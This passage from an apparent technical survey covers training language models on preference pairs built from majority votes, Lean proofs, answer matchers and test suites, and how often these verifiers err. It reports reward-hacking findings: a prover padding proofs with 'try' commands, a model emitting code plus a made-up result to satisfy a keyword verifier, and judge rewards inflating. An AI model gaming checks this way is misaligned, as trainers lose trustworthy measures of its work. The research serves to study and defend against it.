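where V(y) is the number of votes for the answer in solution y and k is the total number of votes. In the ten-sample example, the answer 10 just qualifies with five votes, and the rejected solution ends in 8 or 9. The weight is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. The pair is useless, because both solutions are wrong, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid the correct answer.

After two rounds, this method raised Llama-3-8B from 41.2 to 63.9 on GSM8K and from 14.5 to 19.7 on MATH. Iterative RPO with stored answers reached 64.3 and 20.3, so training without them lowered the score by less than a point on each test. The gain on GSM8K may exaggerate the improvement in reasoning, because much of it could come from learning how to lay out an answer. The starting model had no instruction training and no examples in its prompt, and Jiao and colleagues list 56.7 for the closely related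 Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples.

The researchers also tested ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what features each house has. With n houses and m features, there are (n!)^m ways to fill the grid, which is 216 for three of each and about 25 billion for five of each. Two independent wrong solutions would rarely match, so in the first round the researchers accepted a grid if it appeared at least twice in 16 samples, although solutions that share a mistake can still match.

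Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 11.6 per cent of the puzzles before training, 17.0 after one round and 18.1 after two. The final score was nine puzzles higher than that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which solved 17.2 per cent. Training on pairs ranked by a reward model instead gave 11.3 per cent. Most of the improvement was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0 to 58.2 per cent. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent.

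However, the model was trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, and on about 2,000 variations of them. The larger model had no such training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve on a fixed set of puzzles without being given the solutions, but not how well it would do on new ones.

### How far an answer's frequency can be trusted

The best evidence on this comes from test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions, using its most common answer to each as the label. It uses GRPO instead of preference pairs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 solutions per question and compared each answer's frequency with its correctness. Common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but accuracy in between varied sharply from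 one frequency to the next. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, answers that appeared fewer than about 5 times were relatively reliably wrong, and those that appeared more than about 45 times were relatively reliably right.

Bayes' rule explains this pattern. Let x be an answer's frequency, C the event that it is correct and C̄ the event that it is wrong. Then

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid x)}{P(\bar C\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}+\log\frac{p(x\mid C)}{p(x\mid \bar C)}$$

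The last term is the ratio of how often right answers have frequency x to how often wrong answers do. An answer with 20 votes out of 64 could be a correct answer to a hard question or a popular mistake, so the ratio is close to 1 and the frequency is weak evidence of correctness. If right and wrong answers are equally common overall, the same proportional change in the ratio also has the most effect near 1. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the probability of being correct from 50 to 67 per cent, while doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the probability only from 98 to 99 per cent. In the ten-sample example, both the wrong answer with five votes and the right one with three are in this uncertain range.

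GRPO makes unreliable majority-vote labels more harmful. If a share p of the samples agrees with the majority answer, each of those samples gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 2.65 when 8 of 64 agree and 0.58 when 48 do. A large advantage for a rare success makes sense when a verifier has confirmed the answer, but with majority voting it goes to the least certain labels. Replacing these advantages with fixed ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8 to 20.6 on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 75.0 on MATH-500.

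Avoiding middling answers helped less consistently. When Yu and colleagues took wrong examples only from the rarest answers, the average over three tests rose from 45.9 to 46.1 for that model, fell from 40.3 to 40.0 for a second and rose from 35.3 to 38.7 for a third. Their rule still treats the majority answer as correct however few votes it has, so it does more to keep right answers from being rejected than to keep the model from learning wrong ones. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's later gain, to 52.9, came from a final round of SFT on majority answers.

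Test-time training had already raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 32.7 to 73.0 before these changes. Not all of that rise is evidence that the votes were good, because Qwen models can also improve on this test with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Where reference answers remain

Prasad and colleagues' results are good evidence that preference pairs for school mathematics can be built without reference answers. There is much less evidence that a developer could do without reference answers altogether, because every score in this section comes from comparing test responses with reference answers or running them on established test suites.

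Many of the experiments also used reference data earlier on. Jiao and colleagues used the real APPS tests to remove faulty programs from their SFT data, and they set aside 2,000 mathematics questions with solutions and 500 APPS problems for validation. Prasad and colleagues used about 800 labelled problems from each of GSM8K and MATH to choose settings and checkpoints. For ZebraLogic, which had no such set, they trained for the number of passes that had worked best on MATH.

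These choices can determine whether the method works. In the first round on MATH, Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes that the winning answer needed:

| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected solutions | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 14.5 |
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4 |
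| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8 |

The strictest threshold gave the cleanest pairs but almost no improvement, probably because too few pairs were left. A developer with no labelled problems could count the pairs but could not measure the values in either of the last two columns. Agreement among the model's samples is a poor substitute for those measurements, because training on votes makes the majority answer more common whether or not it is correct.

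## Formal proofs checked by Lean

Majority votes can replace reference answers only when a model's most common answer is usually right. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check a proof without comparing it with a reference proof.

These experiments check proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A user states a theorem in Lean's language and proves it with a series of tactics. A tactic is a command for one step of deduction, such as applying a known theorem, rewriting an expression or splitting the problem into cases. After each tactic, Lean shows the new state, which lists the known facts and remaining goals, or returns an error if the tactic fails. Proofs can use Mathlib, a shared library of over a million lines of formal mathematics.

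### An accepted and a rejected tactic

Here is a short theorem with a proof of one tactic:

```
theorem double_pos (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) :
    0 < x + x := by
  linarith
```

The theorem is that if a real number x is greater than 0, so is x + x. The assumption x > 0 is named h. The tactic `linarith` combines linear inequalities, and here it only has to add h to itself. Lean accepts it and no goals remain, so the proof is complete. Lean rejects the tactic `exact h`, which uses h itself as the proof, because h is about x and the goal is about x + x. In a preference pair, the state before the tactic is the prompt, `linarith` is the chosen response and `exact h` is the rejected one.

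The accepted proof covers every positive real number, whereas a test suite could only try some of them. Lean also checks the steps, which an answer matcher doesn't. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every inference against fixed logical rules, so Lean rejects a proof in which two errors cancel out to give a correct result. The guarantee holds only if the kernel has no bugs. Experimenters must also reject proofs that contain `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

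An experimenter learns less from a rejected proof than from an accepted one. *MathAdv* (2026) compares failed and successful proofs and finds that many of the failures start from a reasonable mathematical idea but go wrong because the model names a lemma that doesn't exist or picks an unsuitable tactic. Lean can also run out of time on a valid proof. A model trained on pairs labelled by Lean therefore learns the language and its library as well as mathematics.

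### BFS-Prover: pairs of single tactics

In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to suggest one tactic at a time. The prover keeps a list of the states it has reached and scores each using the probabilities the model assigned to the tactics leading to it. It takes the state with the best score, tries two new tactics there, adds any new states to the list and repeats. This method, called best-first search, gives the system its name. One of its proofs solves a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor. The last of the proof's three tactics supplies the numbers −2 and 3, and Lean confirms that −2(21n + 4) + 3(14n + 3) = 1.

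The researchers began with about 900,000 formal statements without proofs. In each of ten rounds, the prover searched for proofs, and the successful tactics became training data. The researchers used all of these tactics for SFT and then ran one round of DPO. For a state on a completed proof, the chosen response was the tactic from the proof, and the rejected response was one the model had tried in the same state that caused an error. Step-DPO builds similar pairs for written solutions, but a person or GPT-4 has to find the mistake.

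They tested both versions on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, which come mostly from school mathematics competitions. A pass is one complete search for a proof.

| Training | 64 passes | 2,048 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.58% | 70.38% |
| SFT, then DPO | 64.98% | 70.83% |

DPO's advantage is about one problem at either budget. Xin and colleagues describe it as consistent, but each method's results varied by three or four points between runs. The scores at 64 passes are averages over several runs, so a tiny real improvement is possible.

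Increasing the amount of search helped far more than DPO did. Searches with 2,048 passes solved about 14 more problems than searches with 64. Each pass could expand 600 states with two tactics each, so 2,048 passes allow about 2.5 million tactics per theorem. The best published score, 72.95 per cent, comes from combining proofs found with several different search settings.

The DPO settings may partly explain the small effect. Xin and colleagues set β to 10, a hundred times the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K. With β at 10, the loss on a pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31 once the model has raised the odds of the chosen tactic over the rejected one by only about 10 per cent. After that, the pair has much less influence, so the model stays very close to its SFT version. Xin and colleagues do not report results for a smaller β.

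### Goedel-Prover: small and large budgets

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a whole proof at once, without seeing the proof states in between. After SFT, they tried DPO and GRPO separately. For DPO, they used about 30,000 problems that the SFT model had solved in one to four of 16 attempts, and paired a random correct proof with a random failed one for each problem. For GRPO, the model wrote 16 proofs per problem and received a reward of 8 for each proof that Lean accepted and −8 for each it rejected.

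They also ran a version of DPO with a preference for short proofs. When a problem had several correct proofs, they used the shortest as the chosen response. The table gives the average proof length, the average number of uses of the `try` command per proof, and the miniF2F scores with 32 and 3,200 attempts.

| Training | Proof length | Uses of `try` | pass@32 | pass@3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 298 | 1.50 | 57.5% | 62.7% |
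| DPO | 486 | 10.89 | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| DPO, shortest correct proof | 308 | 1.11 | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| GRPO | 355 | 5.16 | 60.5% | 63.1% |

With 32 attempts, DPO and GRPO each solved about seven more problems than SFT. With 3,200 attempts, GRPO's lead over SFT fell to one problem, but plain DPO still led by about five. GRPO's result may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers compared four ranges of problem difficulty and three ways to score proofs that ran out of time, then chose the settings with the best test scores.

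Lin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's proofs less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The lead could also shrink without any loss of variety. If training doubles the chance that one attempt solves a certain problem, from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 48 to 73 per cent. Within 3,200 attempts, it is practically 100 per cent either way. Such a gain in reliability shows up mainly when attempts are few, as in the Gemma experiment on school mathematics.

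Goedel-Prover's GRPO run fits this account. Average reward rose throughout training, while pass@16 levelled off after about 20 steps. Solving a problem in 12 of 16 attempts instead of 6 earns more reward, but pass@16 counts the problem as solved in both cases.

A later experiment with GRPO suggests that training on Lean's verdicts can also reduce the number of theorems a prover can prove when given many attempts. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes fast models that predict Lean's verdict with 87.8 per cent accuracy. Training on a mix of their predictions and real checks preserved more of the initial prover's pass@32 than training on real checks alone, and pass@1 hardly changed.

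### Shortcuts that Lean accepts

The command `try` runs a tactic and continues whether or not it works. A model can therefore add many `try` lines to a proof at little risk, and one of them may finish it. After DPO, the average proof contained seven times as many of these lines as before. One proof about the digits of a number ends with a long run of them that repeats several tactics.

Lin and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its trainers wanted. Every proof Lean accepts is still valid, however clumsy, because Lean checks validity and not style. But the proofs become longer and slower to check.

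The researchers also think the habit weakens reasoning, but their scores give this little support. Choosing the shortest correct proofs removed the extra `try` commands and kept most of the gain at 32 attempts, so most of it did not depend on them. But at 3,200 attempts, the model that used `try` most also solved the most problems.

Trainers can use preference pairs to favour shorter proofs. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) used Iterative RPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite valid proofs. Some of the pairs contain a valid rewrite and a failed one. Others contain two valid rewrites, and the chosen one is shorter, names fewer lemmas or divides the argument into more parts, depending on the aim. A program can measure all three properties, but the researchers acknowledge that these measures don't show which proof a human maintainer would prefer.

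### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

BFS-Prover's pairs teach a model to avoid errors, but a tactic can be valid and still useless. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, give an example from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. For positive numbers u_i and v_i, the goal is to prove that

$$\sum_i\left(u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}-u_i+v_i\right)\ge 0$$

Lean allows a tactic that moves the v_i into a separate sum. The model may then try to prove that both sums are non-negative, which is impossible. For example, with a single term and u = v = 1, the whole expression is 0, but the part without v is −1.

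OptProver started from a 7-billion-parameter successor to BFS-Prover. The researchers first trained it on proofs it had found itself, then on preference pairs. In the improved version, the rejected tactics included valid ones whose branches had not led to a proof within the search budget. Another variant of DPO gave less weight to tokens that had low probability under the reference model. The table shows how many of 400 optimisation problems each version solved.

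| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53 | 128 |
| Training on its own proofs | 115 | 200 |
| + DPO | 124 | 208 |
| + DPO with unhelpful tactics also rejected | 145 | 214 |
| + DPO with token weights | 145 | 217 |
| + both changes | 151 | 221 |

Plain DPO helped a little. With both changes, preference training added 36 solved problems when the model had one attempt and 21 when it had 32, so the gain again shrank with more attempts. Training on the model's own proofs still contributed more than all the preference training. The researchers compared values of a setting for the token weights on these same 400 problems. With the least successful value, the model solved 131 problems in one attempt instead of 145, so part of that gain may not carry over to new problems.

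The label "unhelpful" is also less certain than Lean's check that a step is valid. Li and colleagues point out that some of the tactics labelled this way might lead to a proof if the search continued.

A prover can be strong without training on preference pairs. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search ...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to BFS-Prover refined by SFT alone. A version with 32 billion parameters solved 86.1 per cent of miniF2F, and 95.1 per cent when a general model divided each theorem into smaller goals. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports 88.1 per cent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, after SFT, reinforcement learning and averaging the parameters of several models. Letting the prover revise its proofs in response to Lean's error messages raised this to 90.4 per cent.

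### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means the same as the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A formal version has to add that the set is not empty, which a mathematician would take for granted. Without that condition the theorem is false, because an empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19 per cent of a model's translations into formal statements differed in meaning from the original.

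Errors of this kind also affect the main benchmark, miniF2F. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 problems in its validation and test sets and found discrepancies between the informal and formal versions of more than half. Sixteen formal statements were impossible to prove. Thirteen of these were in the test set, so no prover could score above 94.7 per cent on that version of the test set. Higher published scores presumably come from versions with some of the statements already repaired.

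More often, the formal statement was too easy. Some statements covered only non-negative numbers where the original covered all real numbers. Others included the answer. For example, a 1984 AIME problem defines a function f and requires solvers to find f(84), but the formal version requires only a proof that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover's successor proved this with a single tactic.

Ospanov and colleagues corrected over 300 formal statements. The SFT version of Goedel-Prover solved 58.2 per cent of the test set before the corrections and 48.4 per cent after, and its stronger successor fell from 82.0 to 74.2 per cent. On the 45 test problems that had differed most from the original competition questions, the SFT version went from 33 solved to 13. These errors don't obviously favour DPO over SFT, since both were tested on the same statements. But a gain of seven problems means less if some of those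 problems were easier than the original questions.

The errors matter more when a system has to translate the problem itself. Ospanov and colleagues combined an automatic translator with Goedel-Prover's successor and gave the combined system the informal problems. Lean accepted a proof for 77.5 per cent of the test set, but the score fell to 49.2 per cent when they gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified statements.

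Training data for provers usually come from such translators. Lin and colleagues translated most of their 1.64 million statements automatically, then had a language model judge four times whether each was faithful. They kept the statements that passed at least two of the four judgments. Such judges can accept far too many wrong translations. When one translator had up to 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge accepted its translations for 97.5 per cent of miniF2F's test problems, while human experts accepted them for 62.7 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the experts read only the first translation that compiled. With one attempt per problem, the judge accepted slightly fewer translations than the experts did.

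Unfaithful statements probably do less harm in training than in testing. A preference pair with a valid proof of an altered theorem still trains the model to write Lean correctly. A false statement normally produces no pair, because none of the model's proofs can succeed.

Even researchers can miss a mistranslation. Lin and colleagues show two translations of a problem that asks for a proof that a = 0, where a is an unknown number in the definition of an even function. Their prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one translation and in none on the other. They call both translations reasonable and attribute the difference to style. As printed, however, the failing version uses a before introducing it. Lean can then treat the later a as a new, unrelated number, and the theorem would falsely state that every real number is 0.

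An accepted proof also gives no evidence about problems that nobody has formalised, and even results on one formal benchmark may not carry over to another. When Lin and colleagues added proofs from Mathlib to their training data, the score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, rose from 13.3 to 15.6 per cent, while the miniF2F score fell from 56.6 to 54.1 per cent. Across their training runs, models that did better on miniF2F tended to do worse on ProofNet.

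## Wrong verdicts from answer matchers and test suites

Answer matchers and test suites are less reliable than Lean, and both sometimes give wrong verdicts. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Either error can put a response on the wrong side of a preference pair.

### Correct answers that a matcher rejects

An answer matcher has to find the final answer in a solution and then decide whether it equals the reference answer. A matcher that takes the last number in the text will extract 3 instead of 12 from a solution that ends "so the answer is 12, as shown in step 3". Even when it extracts the right text, it can reject a correct answer if it compares characters, because 0.5 and 1/2 then count as different answers.

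Math-Verify, an open-source matcher from Hugging Face, parses answers into mathematical expressions, so it can recognise equal answers written in different forms. The program described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it and accepts it if the resulting text is identical to the reference. If not, Math-Verify compares the two mathematically. The program's developers put the reference inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, because parsing it without the command can change the expression. They warn that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

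In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested matchers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Math-Verify accepted 79.9 per cent of the rewrites with its default settings, but only 53.8 per cent when set to read plain expressions instead of LaTeX. A simpler program, which tidies up the text before comparing it, accepted 95.2 per cent. That comparison is slightly uneven, because Xin scored each matcher only on the forms it is meant to handle.

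Whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop or line break, caused 93.0 per cent of the rejections under Math-Verify's default settings. Math-Verify accepted every unreduced fraction. Models don't use all these ways of writing an answer equally often, so these figures are not error rates on real solutions.

Xin also found that another matcher, which allows a relative error of 0.0001, systematically accepts some wrong answers. It accepted every answer that was off by one from a reference of 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, but none that were off by one from a smaller reference. The flaw would never affect AIME, where answers stop at 999.

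In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify and two other matchers on solutions that models wrote to problems from four mathematics collections. They used GPT-4o to decide which solutions were correct, after checking its judgments against human ones. When a matcher accepted an answer, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But the matchers accepted only 86 per cent of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78 per cent on the hardest collection. Fixed rules can easily fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, for instance. The matchers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify recognised only 47 per cent of correct answers.

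*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a matcher had rejected many correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote four solutions to each of about 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher, rejected 226,000 solutions that had a properly marked final answer. Two language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5 per cent) correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

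The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected solutions, not of correct ones. The model wrote about a million solutions, so if most of the others passed, the matcher rejected roughly one correct solution in ten, close to the rate Huang and colleagues measured.

### Judges that accept too much

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. GRPO with this combined verifier averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with Math-Verify alone.

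Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But training with the fine-tuned judge peaked at 55.6, and the reward it gave eventually rose well above what GPT-4o would have given for the same solutions. A model can learn to pass a test without solving the problem, and accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure how well a verifier prevents this.

Judges generally accept more wrong answers than matchers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a comparison of the two on MATH-500 from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong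 ones. But the judge in the earlier programming experiment was too strict, rejecting almost half of the correct functions.

### What HumanEval+ added to HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval of a weak test suite that accepts a wrong program. The task is to return the elements shared by two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorts the shared elements but then converts the result to a set, which does not keep the order. It passes all of HumanEval's tests but fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

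EvalPlus adds tests automatically. ChatGPT first reads a correct solution and suggests difficult inputs. A program then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The researchers also wrote conditions for each task, such as "n must be positive", to remove inputs that the function was not meant to handle. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 tasks as HumanEval but an average of 764.1 tests per task instead of 9.6.

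Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+. Pass@k was lower on HumanEval+ by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent, depending on k. The ranking also changed, as two open 34-billion-parameter models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored above ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval. More thorough tests could likewise reverse the ranking of two training methods.

More tests don't help if the reference solution is wrong, and Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions. Individual tests can also be wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) identifies a faulty benchmark test that requires a function called `empty_dit` to return True for a list whose first item is not empty.

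Stricter tests can also reject valid programs. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

### How wrong verdicts reach the pairs

Even a fairly accurate verifier can mislabel many pairs. The calculation below is the text's own, with error rates chosen for illustration. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, and its errors are independent of each other. A sample can pass by being correct and accepted, with probability p(1 − b), or by being wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)a. The probability that a passing sample is correct is therefore

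$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

By the same reasoning, the probability that a failing sample is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pb}$$

Take a = 0.10 and b = 0.05. On a hard problem with p = 0.2, a passing sample is correct 70 per cent of the time and a failing sample is wrong 99 per cent of the time. On an easy problem with p = 0.8, the figures are 97 and 82 per cent. Drawing the chosen response from the passing samples and the rejected one from the failing samples gives these pairs:

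| Chosen / rejected response | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong (right order) | 69.4% | 79.7% |
| Wrong / wrong | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| Correct / correct | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| Wrong / correct (inverted) | 0.4% | 0.5% |

False positives cause the most harm on hard problems, because the model writes many wrong solutions that could pass. If p falls to 0.02, only 16 per cent of passing samples are correct. False negatives matter more on easy problems, where most solutions are correct.

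Inverted pairs are rare because they require two errors. Far more often, a single error pairs two wrong solutions or two correct ones. Such pairs can still be useful, and Lee and colleagues found that even pairs of wrong solutions slightly improved a model. But they train the model to prefer something other than a correct answer, such as the answer's format.

In practice, a matcher's errors are seldom independent across samples of the same problem. If a model always writes 0.5 and the matcher accepts only 1/2, every correct sample fails. The problem then yields no preference pair, unless a wrong answer passes by mistake and becomes the chosen response. Early in the GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier marked none of the eight samples correct for about 50 per cent of problems, compared with 35 per cent for language-model judges. A DPO experiment that used the same matcher would lose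 these problems too.

### DPO losses for noisy labels

Some versions of DPO allow for mislabelled pairs. Let h be the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let ε be the estimated share of inverted pairs. Conservative DPO combines the losses for both possible orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

With ε = 0.1, this loss is lowest when h = log 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but here the loss rises again beyond that point, which limits how much the model can learn from any one pair. Robust DPO subtracts the second loss instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

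$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If pairs are inverted at random with probability ε, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on correctly ordered pairs. However, individual errors have a larger effect as ε approaches 0.5, because the denominator approaches zero.

Both losses are designed for inverted pairs, which make up less than 1 per cent of the pairs in the table. An ε of 0.005 would hardly change training. Far more pairs contain two wrong or two correct solutions, and these have no right order to recover.

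A second verifier could help more. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, and the experimenter keeps only samples on which the two agree. At p = 0.2, the share of correctly ordered pairs then rises from 69 to about 96 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two matchers are likely to misjudge the same unusual answers.

Cai and colleagues use a related correction for reinforcement learning, reweighting the updates to allow for false negatives. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to another checker. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. It failed in a different study, where the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes. Gupta and Joshi also cite work on preference-based reinforcement learning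 in which the errors depended on features of the responses. In that work, a method designed for noisy labels sometimes did badly, and one not designed for them often did better.

### Errors that slow training and errors that redirect it

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect of verifier errors depends more on their pattern than on how common they are. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse its progress. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

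Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors using Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In their theory, the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Something similar holds for preference pairs. In the calculation above, if q is the share of samples that pass, the share of rightly ordered pairs minus the share of inverted ones is

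$$\frac{p(1-p)\,J}{q(1-q)}$$

On balance, the pairs therefore favour correct answers whenever J is positive. With the example's error rates, J is 0.85.

Some models tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although J was still positive, at 0.4. The Llama result deserves at least as much weight, because Qwen models can improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Random errors can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps or a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

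Wrong reference answers are more harmful when they match the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's wrong answers as references, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Majority voting produces the same kind of label when the model's most common answer is wrong.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to a perfect verifier and trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. False negatives delayed learning but did not usually prevent it. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

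False positives were more harmful. In one experiment, the model reached 85.6 per cent accuracy with a correct verifier. Another verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with it and still did the arithmetic, but accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. When the word was "python", the model wrote code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

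GRPO explains both results. Learning stops once almost every response contains the word, because almost all then earn the same reward, so the damage depends on what happens before that point. Solutions that began with "Certainly" were mostly sound, so rewarding them did little harm. Responses with "python" were usually wrong, and rewarding them made correct solutions without the word look worse than average.

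The verifier's initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also had the verifier accept wrong answers close to the correct one, and accuracy stalled. When the verifier accepted only those on one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely repaired the stalled runs, but the "python" run needed it on every second step.

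Egashira and colleagues did not test DPO. Offline DPO should be less exposed to this problem because its samples are collected before training, so the model cannot find new verifier errors as it trains. But it can still learn from errors already in the pairs. If a word helps wrong solutions pass, that word will appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Repeated rounds and online DPO send new samples to the same verifier, so the risk probably grows with each round.

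### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Tests for larger programming tasks often reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. Engineers reviewed the problems to remove unfair ones. For each problem, a model reads a bug report or feature request and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model cannot see.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems. The tests for 35.5 per cent required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. The tests for another 18.8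 per cent checked features that the description left out. In one case, the tests covered three faults when the description covered only one.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. The true share for the whole benchmark may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

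OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Besides tests that are too strict, the engineers found tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, and chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks.

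The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks, or about 587. If 30 per cent are broken, about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak tests could explain many of those passes. Others may come from correct guesses about unstated requirements or from knowledge of the original code. A higher score on the broken tasks is therefore poor evidence of better programming.

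### The same error in training and testing

A verifier's errors are most misleading when the same verifier labels the training pairs and scores the final test. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and writes half of its correct answers as fractions and half as decimals, but the matcher accepts only fractions. The model scores 30. Because the chosen responses all use fractions, training teaches the model to write fractions, and its score can rise to 60 although it solves no new problems. A matcher that accepted both forms would have given 60 before and after training.

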